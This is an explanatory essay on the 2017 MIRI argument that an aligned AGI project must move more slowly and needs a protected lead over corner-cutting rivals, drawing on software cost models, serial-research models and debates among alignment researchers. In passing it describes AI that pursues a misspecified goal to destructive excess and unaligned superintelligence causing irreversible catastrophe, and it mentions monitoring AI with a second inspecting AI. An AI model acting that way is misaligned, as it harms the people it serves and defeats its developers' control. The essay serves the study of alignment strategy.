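# The argument that aligned AGI projects must be slower and need a safe lead

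## What does the argument claim, and what was it answering?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, including science and engineering. Researchers disagree about where the threshold lies. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions and proposes a scale that grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. The argument about leads concerns the first systems so capable that a mistake in building them could be irreversible, wherever they fall on such a scale.

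Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates the difficulty with a common example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps fetching water until the room floods. A machine scored only on whether the cauldron is full would have reason to do the same, since it can never be certain that the cauldron is full and each extra bucket makes it slightly more likely. The room floods because Mickey's instruction left out most of what he cared about, not because of any malice.

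Around 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit he co-founded, argued that a careful AGI project would take much longer than a corner-cutting one. A careful project does the work needed for a reasonable chance of an aligned AGI, while a corner-cutting project has the same ideas and computing power but skips that work. They argued that if both started from the same point, the careful project would lose. To win, it would need a lead of a year or more, which it would have to protect by keeping its discoveries secret and then use for safety work.

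Other alignment researchers were trying to make such a lead unnecessary. By late 2016 Paul Christiano, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, was urging the field to study "prosaic" AGI, which developers might build with roughly today's machine learning methods and without new insight into intelligence. Research on aligning this kind of AGI is called prosaic alignment. Christiano wanted alignment methods that added so little overhead that careful developers need not fall behind.

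The alignment tax is the extra time, money or lost performance involved in building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The idea goes back to Yudkowsky, who framed it as development time, and Christiano popularised the term. By October 2019, Christiano had included it in his map of the field, *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano 2019), where the researcher Rohin Shah described it in a comment as the extra technical cost of safety. Christiano (2020) discussed ways to reduce it in *Current work in AI alignment*. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic wiki entry *Alignment tax* follows him in separating two responses, which are getting developers to accept the tax and making it smaller. The low-tax thesis is the view that researchers can make the tax small enough for competing developers to accept.

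So the two camps disagreed partly, but not only, about the size of one quantity. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* opens with a summary that describes his remaining disagreements with MIRI as "messy" and not yet made precise by anyone.

### The argument in steps

The case for a lead is spread over several texts. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Aligning an AGI adds calendar time. Given the same ideas and the same computing power, the careful project finishes much later than the corner-cutting one (Yudkowsky's estimate was at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less).
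2. Extra researchers cannot buy back much of that time. Some steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so a project has to take them in sequence however many people it employs. This is serial time.
3. Alignment rules out some fast designs. Developers have to know what the parts of their system are doing and why the whole is safe, and some of the quickest routes to a capable system do not allow that.
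4. The work needs rare skill and strict secrecy. Somebody with real technical authority must be able to foresee failures that good engineers ordinarily miss. The project also needs closure, the ability to keep its ideas, code and models from outsiders by default.
5. A corner-cutting rival with the same ideas can finish first and cause a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.
6. A careful project therefore needs a safe lead, long enough to do the extra safety work and act on the result before a rival catches up.

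The conclusion depends mainly on three claims: alignment work delays a project, there are limits to how much hiring can reduce the delay, and a reckless rival would be dangerous. If alignment adds no calendar time, a careful project can move as fast as the others. Reckless projects would still be dangerous, so it would still have to reach AGI before them or stop them some other way, but the argument would no longer show that it needs a head start of a year or more. Much of the case for secrecy would also fail, because secrecy was meant to protect the head start.

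If safety work does delay a careful project but more researchers can shorten the delay, the project could make up for it with greater resources instead of a head start. A rich laboratory or a government could start level with its rivals and use its extra staff and computing power to do the safety work in parallel.

The claim about catastrophe could also be wrong. Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, might be gradual enough for people to notice a badly aligned system and correct it, or other AI systems might be able to contain it. In that case a careful developer could come second and still do some good. It would lose customers and influence by being slow, which is bad for the developer and perhaps for everyone else, but humanity's survival would no longer depend on its speed. The argument would then show only that a lead is useful to a careful project,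 not that the project needs one.

Whether alignment limits the choice of design affects when safety work has to start. If alignment rules out no fast designs, a developer can build the quickest system it knows how to build, or copy whoever is in front, and align the system afterwards, though that may still take months or years. The developer would not need to decide, long before AGI, to favour approaches that are easier to understand. MIRI called for that decision, which would lose most of its urgency.

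The need for unusual skill is separate from the need for secrecy. If the skill is common, any competent laboratory with a lead will do, and it doesn't need an unusual person in charge. If secrecy is unnecessary, the project can publish and get help from the whole research community, but its lead would then have to come from computing power or talent, since everyone would have its ideas. Yudkowsky thought leaks would be fatal because he expected that, if the key ideas escaped from a project on course for an alignable AGI, outsiders could build a non-alignable one sooner and with 10% as much labour (*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, 2022). On that estimate, a leak would both shorten the careful project's lead and spare its rivals the most laborious part of the research.

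The argument also assumes, outside its six steps, that nobody can hold all developers to the same pace. If governments could, a careful project would have its extra time without being ahead of anyone. The steps give a condition for success, but they don't establish that a careful project can get a lead or that it would be wise to race for one. Someone can accept all six and conclude that no project should be trying to build AGI at all.

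### The exchange with Robin Hanson

Parts of the argument go back to late 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog. They mainly argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. They also discussed whether ordinary caution would be enough and whether a small team could get ahead of everyone else and stay there, though how much slower a careful team would be was not central to the debate. MIRI later collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

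Hanson thought that developers who agreed the problem was serious would isolate their systems, test the systems' values and slow down enough to keep track of what was happening. He saw the most overconfident project leaders as the danger. Yudkowsky replied that this caution would not work, because a safe AI had to be able to make a billion successive changes to itself without altering its ultimate goals, and nobody had the mathematics for that. Until somebody did, he argued, good intentions and slower development would not save anyone. Testing could not replace the missing mathematics, he wrote, because developers test a system under different conditions from those in which it will later act. Hanson asked why watching AIs pass through near-human levels would reveal nothing useful about their later values. He also asked why it would not be enough to persuade other researchers that the problem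 was as hard as Yudkowsky said, since they would then hold off until they had a solution.

That last question bears directly on the later argument because if Yudkowsky had persuaded the whole field, no project would cut corners, and a careful project would have nobody to stay ahead of. He thought the difficulty was fundamentally technical, since persuasion could reduce the number of careless researchers but could not supply the missing mathematics.

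Hanson's example of how hard it is to stay ahead was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for the people who build computer tools, and his team worked on that. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He expected the same of AI, with people who start from scratch on their own rarely beating established groups that share their improvements. If that is right, secrecy slows down the project it is meant to protect.

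Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, which a small group might have before anyone else. He also made an early form of the claim about serial time in the debate, writing that ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do the work of a hundred researchers working for a hundred years. He meant this as a general point about why more minds can't replace more time, and did not apply it to alignment research in particular. Near the end, Hanson observed that if an AI's rapid growth took two years and outsiders noticed after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

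In the years that followed, others put the speed question more bluntly to the institute, then called the Singularity Institute. They asked how the safer design could arrive first if, other things equal, a constrained project should move more slowly than an unconstrained one. In 2008 Yudkowsky's answer would have relied on insight. By 2017 he was looking for a project that had the resources of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and kept its research private enough to preserve its advantage.

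### The texts of 2017

Yudkowsky wrote a page on the claim about development time, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, for Arbital, a website for explanations of technical subjects. The reading list in *Alignment tax* dates it to 22 February 2017. He was answering people who accepted the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good goals. They still doubted that building an aligned AGI would take significantly longer than building an unaligned one. Yudkowsky found their doubt hard to understand, and ended the page by asking what he was missing.

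That spring, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that the institute's senior staff now thought AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had previously expected. One reason was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the best human Go players without, in MIRI's view, any large conceptual advance. MIRI also announced that it would keep some of its new research private until at least late 2017, partly to reduce the risk of speeding up AGI and leaving less time for alignment work. It promised to explain why alignment might need a major research effort over several years, and to set out practical guidelines for AGI projects.

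In November Yudkowsky published his dialogues on security mindset, the habit of building a system from a short, checkable argument that it is safe, instead of blocking the failures one can think of. That month he also wrote the document on adequate projects, an informal reply to an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. It lists six standards, including the resources to produce a lead of a year or more over less cautious competitors. Yudkowsky thought that no project at the time came close to meeting all six. The document was not made public until 30 May 2022, so for more than four years outsiders had only the shorter statements.

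The most compact of those came in December 2017, in the fundraising post where MIRI (2017) set out its strategic background. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would need a stable period in which to work out what it wants, and before that, an end to the present danger that somebody builds a catastrophic AGI. MIRI thought the most likely way to end the danger was a technology developed with the help of a minimal aligned AGI, meaning one with only the capabilities needed for that job, because every further capability makes alignment harder. Whoever built it would have to understand how the system solved its problems, and would need a large enough lead to "spend a substantial amount of time on safety measures". MIRI calls a developer that meets its standards an operationally adequate project.

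Finally, MIRI wanted leading researchers to steer early towards kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align, because it did not expect that most approaches could be aligned after the fact "without long, multi-year delays".

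## Why would an aligned AGI take longer to build?

In Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky stated his estimate of the delay (at least 50% or two years, whichever is less) as a proposition that readers could vote on. It compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. The careful project hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%. The other project cuts every corner it can and produces an unaligned superintelligence of unlimited scope. The proposition is true if the careful project takes at least that much longer in the ordinary case.

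So if the corner-cutting project needs *T* years, the smallest delay that makes the proposition true is min(0.5*T*, 2) years:

| Corner-cutting project (*T*) | Half of *T* | Minimum delay | Careful project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | at least 1.5 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | at least 6 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | at least 12 years |

The two-year limit applies once *T* passes four years, and when *T* is ten years the minimum delay is only 20% of *T*. A lead of exactly one year would cover the minimum delay only if the corner-cutting project needed two years or less. Yudkowsky did not specify when *T* starts, which makes it hard to estimate. It might be a year or two if both projects already have every idea they need, and much longer if they still have research to do.

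A 25% chance of success is low, and a project that wanted 90% would presumably take even longer. But no real company skips every precaution. A company that tests its products and wants customers to trust them already spends some time on caution, so a careful project would lag behind it by less than the proposition implies.

### Where the extra time would go

Yudkowsky's short explanation was that an aligned project needs extra code and extra testing, and can't do everything the fastest way. The Arbital page gives a longer list, which includes components that a corner-cutting project would never build. Giving an AI the right values takes more machinery than giving it a reward button or training it to obey orders. Developers also need tools for seeing what the system is doing, perhaps including a second AI, trained on different data, that inspects the first.

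A careful project's programmers would also have to build by hand some parts of the system that a rival could leave to its AI. The rival can let its AI improve itself freely, but the careful project would allow this only in parts that are small enough to be fairly safe and that nobody vitally needs to understand.

If a design is safe only when people approve every major action, the system also can't act faster than people can review its plans, however much computing power it has. Before it acts, programmers might hold a long conversation with it about what it expects to happen, while colleagues slow it down to examine its internal reasoning. A careful project would also be quicker to stop when something surprising happened, and it would wait until its programmers understood the cause, while a rival might try one patch after another until its system seemed to run again.

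Some kinds of extra work delay a project more than others. A separate team could build the inspecting AI while others build the main system, which might add a lot of work but little delay, whereas stopping to understand a surprise holds up everyone.

Yudkowsky thought an aligned AGI would take longer to build even if his list was wrong, because engineers build things they don't fully understand to be much stronger than necessary. Some Roman bridges have stood for two thousand years, probably longer than their designers required. If engineers had known in advance that the Space Shuttle's O-rings, a set of rubber seals, would fail, they could have put their extra effort there. Developers of the first AGI would not know which part was going to fail, so they would have to take precautions everywhere.

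This is a good argument if developers couldn't recover from the first serious failure. If early failures are small and visible, developers can see which parts are weak and strengthen only those, which is much less work than over-engineering everything. The size of the delay, like the danger, therefore depends partly on the answer to Hanson's question about what people could learn from watching AIs pass through near-human levels.

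### Comparisons with other engineering

Yudkowsky also argued from the record of other fields. He listed six demands that a customer might make of a system:

- that it be safe at all
- that it work the first time in conditions nobody could test
- that it withstand strong forces
- that it reliably avoid a single catastrophic failure
- that it hold up when something is searching hard for unusual ways through it
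- that it match a user's complicated wishes

In his experience, any one of these, in a strong form, normally added at least 50% to development time. An aligned AGI would have to meet several at once, and he thought it would be unusual for a project facing even two to take less than 50% longer.

His examples vary in quality. Engineers check a space probe with extraordinary care because they cannot repair it after launch, which is a close parallel to an AI that has to be right the first time. He also compared rockets with aeroplanes and nuclear power plants with coal plants, but these are different products, and caution accounts for only part of the difference in cost. Several of his figures are guesses. He wrote that surgeons "probably" need at least 50% longer to operate on people than they would to operate on large plants if killing one in ten were acceptable, and he wondered whether Soviet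 experience would confirm his point about nuclear plants.

OpenBSD, an operating system developed mainly for security, is a more useful case. Yudkowsky guessed that its review process added much more than 50% to the time spent on each function. But its developers also keep the system small. In his November 2017 dialogue for MIRI, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a security expert called Coral says that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, does. A project that takes three times as long over each function but builds a tenth as many may still finish first. The same could be true of AGI, since the careful project needs only a minimal aligned AGI, while its rival in the proposition is building an unlimited superintelligence. Yudkowsky's comparison doesn't show how much time the smaller goal would save.

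### More work or more time?

Software cost models provide a better test, because they estimate the effort needed to build the same program to different standards. COCOMO II is one such model, fitted to data from 161 projects. According to the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), a program whose failure would be slightly inconvenient takes 0.82 times the normal effort, and one whose failure could kill people takes 1.26 times. The most reliable version therefore takes 54% more effort than the least reliable.

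The 54% increase is close to Yudkowsky's 50%, but it is measured in person-months, and he was writing about calendar time. In COCOMO II, time grows roughly as the cube root of effort, because a project with more work normally has a larger team. For an average large project, the exponent is 0.328. Raising 1.54 to that power gives 1.15, so 54% more work takes 15% more time. A careful project would need about 3.4 times as much work to take 50% longer.

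The manual includes a worked example, an average program of 100,000 lines. Applying the two reliability ratings to it, and then changing the size of the team, gives these estimates:

| Version of the program | Person-months | Calendar months | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least reliable | 481 | 28 | 17 |
| Most reliable, normal team | 739 | 32 | 23 |
| Most reliable, same team as the least reliable | 739 | 43 | 17 |
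| Most reliable, team enlarged to finish early | 843 | 27 | 31 |

With the normal team, caution adds four months. If the careful project can't hire anyone, it adds fifteen, which is the full 54% delay. If the project can employ 31 people, the delay disappears, although rushing adds 14% to the work. The model therefore supports Yudkowsky's figure only when the number of staff is fixed. He did fix it in the November dialogue, where Coral gives the same estimate for two projects with identical "tools, insights, people, and resources" and calls it a very optimistic lower bound. The Arbital proposition holds only ideas and computing power equal, so a careful project could hire its way out of the delay. COCOMO II can't settle the separate question, about serial time, of whether extra people can speed up alignment research as they speed up ordinary programming.

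A careful AGI would also be a bigger system because it would include monitoring tools and perhaps an inspecting AI. In COCOMO II, a program with the highest reliability rating takes about 50% longer to build than one half its size with the lowest rating, even with a normal team. Doubling the code seems plausible given Yudkowsky's list, though nobody has measured the increase for AGI.

The model also leaves out the time needed to work out what to build, which may be the largest delay. Its estimates run from when a project has settled its requirements to when the finished product passes its acceptance test. Nobody has written an agreed set of requirements for an aligned AGI, so producing one would add to these estimates.

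A second source of data is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the rest of a computer). Its developers proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires. One of them reported in microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) that it cost less than $400 a line, excluding one-off spending on tools and proof libraries. That was only two to three times the cost of Pistachio, a well-engineered kernel that experienced people built in a similar university setting without such a proof. The comparison is nearly fair because the products and teams were alike. If time grew with effort as it does in COCOMO II, the proof would have added about 26% to 43% to the schedule. With a team of fixed size, the proof would have doubled or tripled the schedule.

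Doing something for the first time takes more work. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the project took about 25 person-years, including new research and new tools, and thinks it could repeat the work in under 10. The builders of the first aligned AGI would also have to do this first-time work. They would have no specification to prove their system against, whereas the seL4 team could write one. But seL4 is encouraging too. By the usual rule of thumb, certifying software to a high security standard by conventional means costs $1,000 a line, more than twice what the proof cost, and gives less assurance. Better methods made caution cheaper, and supporters of the low-tax thesis hope the same will happen in AI.

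Yudkowsky's most dramatic figure was for NASA, which he said had written almost entirely bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. The best-known example of such code is the Space Shuttle's flight software. He gave no source for the figure, which also measures cost rather than time. Under COCOMO II's schedule equation, 100 times the effort would take about four and a half times as long, although that is far outside the range its reliability ratings cover. If the NASA figure is even roughly right, extreme caution can add much more than 50% to development time. Anyone applying the figure to AGI would still need to explain why AGI should resemble the Shuttle more than seL4.

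### Can a careless project always go faster?

All these comparisons assume that caution takes extra time. In the dialogue, Amber, an investor in a drone company, hopes that careful engineers might work so much more cleanly that a secure product would reach the market before an insecure one. Coral, speaking for MIRI, answers that anyone with the same tools and insights can turn an unusually fast careful method into an even faster careless one.

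Part of this is simple logic. Consider every way of building a working AGI from a given stock of ideas. Some of these produce an aligned system. The fastest of the aligned routes can't be quicker than the fastest route overall, because it is itself one of the routes:

fastest route of any kind ≤ fastest aligned route

The delay is the difference between the time needed to build an aligned AGI and the shortest time needed to build any working AGI, so it is zero or more. The argument doesn't establish that the delay is 50%, or two years, or even more than zero. If the quickest way to build a working AGI happened to produce an aligned one, there would be no delay. To show that the careless version is strictly faster, Coral would need to identify a time-consuming step that a project could skip without breaking the system.

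Amber notices this gap and asks whether ordinary bugs would stop careless engineers from making software at all. Coral answers that companies routinely fix the bugs that turn up in ordinary testing and then ship the product, leaving holes that appear only when someone looks for them. That is true of a great deal of software, and it suggests that a rival can skip protection against rare failures, because the product works without it for long enough to sell. The rival still has to do any work that also prevents everyday failures, so that work doesn't slow the careful project down relative to its rivals.

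The passages marked as comments beside the Arbital proposition read like Yudkowsky's own asides, and no replies from other people appear there. But readers of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* did object. One offered the counterexample of PayPal, which succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud, though its founders hadn't known at the start that fraud would be a problem. Fighting fraud was part of what made the business work, so skipping it would not have sped PayPal up. Another reader, who had worked in fraud prevention, asked whether lax security was a mistake at all, since companies lose a small and predictable amount to fraud each year and stopping all of it would cost them more.

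Both replies concern losses a company can survive and learn from. PayPal, for example, could discover fraud and then fix it. If an AGI's first serious failure is irreversible, the market can't punish the careless developer in time, and rivals can most easily skip the precautions that matter most. One reader accepted Coral's point and further argued that if several competitors are trying to build AI, and some expect the winner to dominate everyone else, the first AI built will probably be insecure.

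The inequality compares the best that anyone could do with a set of ideas, but real projects don't follow the fastest possible route. A company that is careless about safety may be careless about other things too. A well-run careful project could beat a badly run careless one if good management saved more time than the safety work added, but it would still lose to a careless rival that was equally well run.

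### Planning optimism

Yudkowsky suspected that people who expected almost no delay were being too optimistic about schedules, as people often are. On the Arbital page he recalled an experiment in which some students predicted a best case and others an average case. The two groups' predictions were indistinguishable, and the actual results were usually slightly worse than the students' worst case. He also mentioned the early AI researchers who assigned computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project. He thought anyone planning an aligned AGI should assume that one of the important ideas would take 500% more work than expected or require solving a deep problem in AI.

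However, optimism about schedules affects both projects. If everything in AI takes twice as long as people expect, the percentage gap between the careful project and the corner-cutting one stays the same. Optimism widens that gap only if people underestimate alignment work by a larger factor than the rest of the work.

An aligned AGI might take longer to build partly because alignment was the newer problem in 2017, with fewer finished projects to learn from. The delay also can't fall below zero, so if someone's most likely estimate is close to zero, almost any surprise would make it longer. This is a fair criticism of people who expected no delay, but it gives no reason to choose a delay of 50% over one of 20%. Yudkowsky asked whether any experienced software manager would believe that building a safe, partly superhuman intelligence would take only 1.5 times as long as cutting all the corners.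 A manager who used COCOMO II might reply that, with enough staff, the top reliability rating normally adds 15%, but would also want to know whether the requirements had been written.

### Can safety work make a system better?

Careful work can make ordinary software easier to maintain. The USC Center for Software Engineering's manual estimates that the least reliable programs take 1.23 times the normal effort to maintain, compared with 1.07 times for the most reliable. Skimping on reliability therefore saves a company work before release but adds some of it back later. This gives ordinary companies some reason to work carefully, but it doesn't help a careful project that is trying to build AGI first.

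*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from 2024, goes further and argues that alignment work can make AI systems more capable from the start. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. RLHF makes models less toxic and also better at conversation and many other tasks, which is why the leading laboratories all adopted it. The essay quotes a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers found that alignment training improved their large models. Only the smaller ones, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), lost some ability.

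This is evidence against the idea that safety and usefulness always conflict, but it is weaker evidence about whether alignment delays a project. One commenter on the essay asked what would happen if a company told its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness. The commenter doubted that the model would lose any ability and thought it might gain some, since users already complain about refusals. This is the same as Coral's argument that a rival can keep the part of the method that makes the model useful and drop the part that makes it safe.

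Another commenter pointed out that "alignment tax" can mean several things. It can mean how much the average piece of alignment work reduces a system's usefulness, and RLHF suggests that such work may increase usefulness instead. It can also mean how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one. The essay's writers agreed that alignment work can improve capabilities without making safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. Yudkowsky's proposition is about the difficulty of building safe AI, so RLHF doesn't refute it.

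If rivals adopt a safety technique because customers like the results, a careful project doesn't fall behind by using it too. The delay comes only from work that nobody would do for commercial reasons, mainly precautions against failures that customers won't notice until it is too late. A developer who thinks RLHF and its successors will cover most of the problem should expect a short delay. According to the essay, RLHF probably wouldn't cover most of the problem or scale to much more capable systems.

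They hoped that researchers would find something better. In the best case they could imagine, a technique would remove the danger and be so useful that nobody could build a competitive AGI without it. Every project would then have to use it, so being careful would add no delay. The careful project could finish ahead of its rivals only if it found the technique first and they didn't know about it, in which case it would already have a lead.

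## How much of alignment research cannot be hurried?

In the COCOMO II example, a larger team removed the whole delay. Adding people works for ordinary programming because a manager with a finished specification can divide the program among them. Yudkowsky thought alignment research was harder to divide, and explained why in a post about economic growth, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky 2013). "FAI" stood for Friendly AI, his term at the time for aligned AI.

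Yudkowsky pictured a race between friendly and unfriendly AI, and thought humanity would most likely lose it because of what he called the "serial research depth" of the problem. Friendly AI needed the mathematics of stable self-improvement that he had told Hanson was missing, and the later insights in such a theory have to wait for the earlier ones. People building unfriendly AI could more easily cobble together separate pieces and make more use of raw computing power, so extra people and chips would speed up unfriendly AI more. Economic growth supplies both, so he hoped for slow growth and for a deadline of 2055 instead of 2035. He did not recommend deliberately slowing the economy, which he thought would achieve very little and could be risky.

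The argument depends on a difference between alignment research and other AGI research. As one reader pointed out, if growth speeds up both equally, slower growth delays the end of the race without changing who wins. Christiano objected that the post relied on a long list of claims, and he put the chance that all of them were true at less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. He put the odds that friendly AI was harder to parallelise at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 (67% to 80%). He based those odds on judgement and had no data on how research fields progress.

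Adding researchers can't shorten serial research, but another critic thought economic growth might, by making each researcher faster. If the economy grows while the population stays the same, each researcher has better tools and spends less time on chores, and so gets further in one career before a successor has to learn the field from scratch.

### A model with a 25-year floor

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, put numbers on the idea in a short 2022 note. In his example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into independent pieces that one person can each finish in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each. The chains can run in parallel, but each step in a chain needs the result of the previous one, so adding a second person to a chain saves no time.

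With a sensible division of labour, the work would take this long:

| Researchers | Years to finish | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | too few people |
| 20 | 50 | too few people |
| 40 | 25 | both limits at once |
| 184 | 25 | the chains (the other work is done after 5 years) |
| 10,000 | 25 | the chains |

Doubling the team halves the time, up to 40 people. Adding more people doesn't shorten it further, because four people are still working through the chains after everyone else has finished.

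Soares then supposed that AGI is 26 years away, so the four chains finish with a year to spare. If somebody's research brings AGI forward by two years, the chains are a year short. This is fatal even if the same research completes all 900 years of the other work, because that work would have been finished in time anyway. Soares was answering colleagues who defended research that advanced AI capabilities on the grounds that it advanced alignment more. In his view, they were using up the scarce kind of time to get work done that could easily be done later.

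In general, if the total work is *W* person-years, the longest chain is *L* years and there are *N* researchers, then

time needed ≥ the larger of *W*/*N* and *L*

Hiring more researchers reduces the time needed for work that can be divided among them, but it doesn't shorten the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. That chain sets the minimum time for the project, even if 75% or 99% of the work is easy to divide.

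A long chain of serial alignment work does not by itself show that a careful project needs a long lead, because building an unaligned AGI also requires serial work. If both projects have all the people they can use, the careful one finishes later by roughly the difference between their longest chains. If aligned AGI takes 25 serial years and unaligned AGI takes 24, a one-year lead is enough. If unaligned AGI takes only five, the careful project needs a 20-year lead, which no company could hope for. One reader asked Soares how many serial years unaligned AGI needed, and guessed he would say few more, if any. That guess fits Yudkowsky's view in 2013, but nobody has measured either chain.

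Researchers can also start on the chains of sequential steps long before anyone is close to AGI, and they don't have to work for the project that eventually builds it. A lead only has to cover the steps still unfinished when AGI is close. Soares's numbers therefore support slowing the whole field, or starting theoretical work early, more directly than a lead of a year or two.

### Which work is serial?

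Soares thought the clearest example of serial work was theory, particularly finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimisation. He compared this to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which he thought required someone to withdraw for years and rethink the basic ideas. He also thought that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation learns the techniques, sees what is wrong with the framing and replaces it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he argued, five years of frantic effort by a huge field won't be enough, and he considered even 25 years optimistic.

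He put the study of finished systems at the other extreme. If people could partly understand an AI and had good tools for looking inside it, many researchers could each examine a different piece of its behaviour. Most current work fell between the two extremes, and he expected it to be easier to divide among researchers the closer it came to observing existing models.

A critic noticed that Soares's examples of serial work all come from mathematics and theoretical physics. Engineering is much easier to divide among many people, and the critic pointed to the speed of technological progress in wartime. A defender of Soares replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew even in principle how to do it. Once somebody had found a framework, thousands of engineers could work on it at once. They therefore disagree about how much of the remaining work comes before such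 a framework is found. Someone who expects to align AGI by improving today's training methods will think that the field already has one.

Several readers doubted that the field needed a finished theory. One suggested that imperfect methods might be enough if they could align systems of about human level, which would then help to align their successors. This plan replaces one 25-year chain of research with a series of shorter ones, each of which has to finish before developers build the next system, so it works best if takeoff is gradual.

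Other lessons may be unavailable until stronger models exist. A commenter gave the example of image-recognition networks. Small networks trained on handwritten digits learn internal filters that make little sense to people, while the filters in deeper networks trained on photographs are mostly interpretable. Years spent studying only the small networks would have taught researchers little about the large ones. Delaying AGI gives more time for theory, but work that requires studying a near-AGI system can't start until there is one. That work has to happen between getting such a system and facing a dangerous one. A project with a lead has a longer interval in which to do it, though Soares expected that interval to be a handful of years at best.

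### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

Soares gave a second reason for thinking that hiring would not help. He said that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in about a quarter of the time. Yudkowsky and Christiano pursued separate programmes that did not speed each other up. Three other researchers, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy, each started in another direction. Assistants and good support might make one such person twice as fast. Soares had tried several times to get people capable of leading research to work in the same direction, and had failed.

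He gave the example of a world in which every leading researcher's approach would succeed after 30 years of study, so a hundred approaches would take as long as one. Readers objected that the length of a research programme is uncertain, so starting more of them raises the chance that one finishes early. Suppose each programme takes 30 years on average and is equally likely to succeed in any year, however long it has been running. If *n* of them run independently, the first success comes after an average of 30/*n* years, or three years for ten programmes, which is as fast as if their work stacked perfectly.

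The answer changes if every programme needs some minimum time. With a minimum of *m* years and the same average, the first success comes after

*m* + (30 − *m*)/*n* years

If *m* is 20, ten programmes take 21 years on average and a hundred take just over 20. Running independent programmes reduces delays from bad luck, but not the time taken by steps that every successful approach requires. It also helps much less if the approaches share a mistaken assumption and fail together.

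Soares's failed attempts to combine researchers are weak evidence about what is possible. One reader remarked that a good researcher shouldn't expect to be an equally good manager. Another blamed incentives, because academic journals expect authors to build on earlier work, while the online forums where much alignment research appeared rewarded people for inventing their own terms and methods. If so, a well-run laboratory could get more from a large team than the field had managed in 2022. But the laboratory would have to choose which approach everyone works on, and it may choose a bad one.

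### Can AI do the waiting?

In 2022, Jan Leike, who led alignment teams at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, proposed building an AI that was capable and trustworthy enough to do alignment research. People would use it to help align more capable systems instead of solving the whole problem themselves. He thought the field was short of talented people, and that such an AI would let it use computing power to do researchers' work.

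Jan Leike told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI gave him and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, four years to make this work and promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. People who have to do only one task in a thousand can produce up to a thousand times as much. Leike hoped that if AI capabilities suddenly accelerated, automated researchers could keep up by doing thousands of years' worth of work every week.

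AIs that did thousands of years of work a week would finish Soares's 900 person-years almost at once. The effect on the chains depends on whether the extra work comes from more copies or from faster thinking. A million copies of an AI that thinks at human speed would still need 25 years. An AI that finished its own steps instantly, and left one-thousandth of each chain to people, would need nine days. Leike mentioned both advantages in his 2022 proposal, that machines work faster than people and can try more things in parallel, but only speed shortens a chain directly. More copies help indirectly if they can guess at later steps in advance, or if they can try everything at once instead of running a careful sequence of experiments.

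By January 2026 Leike thought a human-level automated researcher was in sight. In his essay *Alignment is not solved* he reported that Anthropic's Claude models wrote almost all of his colleagues' research code, ran standard experiments mostly on their own and did most of the transcript reading. The effect on output was still modest. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If either choice would leave a team equally productive, the tools help it as much as 11% to 33% more staff would.

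A case from mathematics shows how much AI can speed up research under the right conditions. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company had published in September. Andrew Wiles had spent about seven years, mostly alone, finding the original proof.

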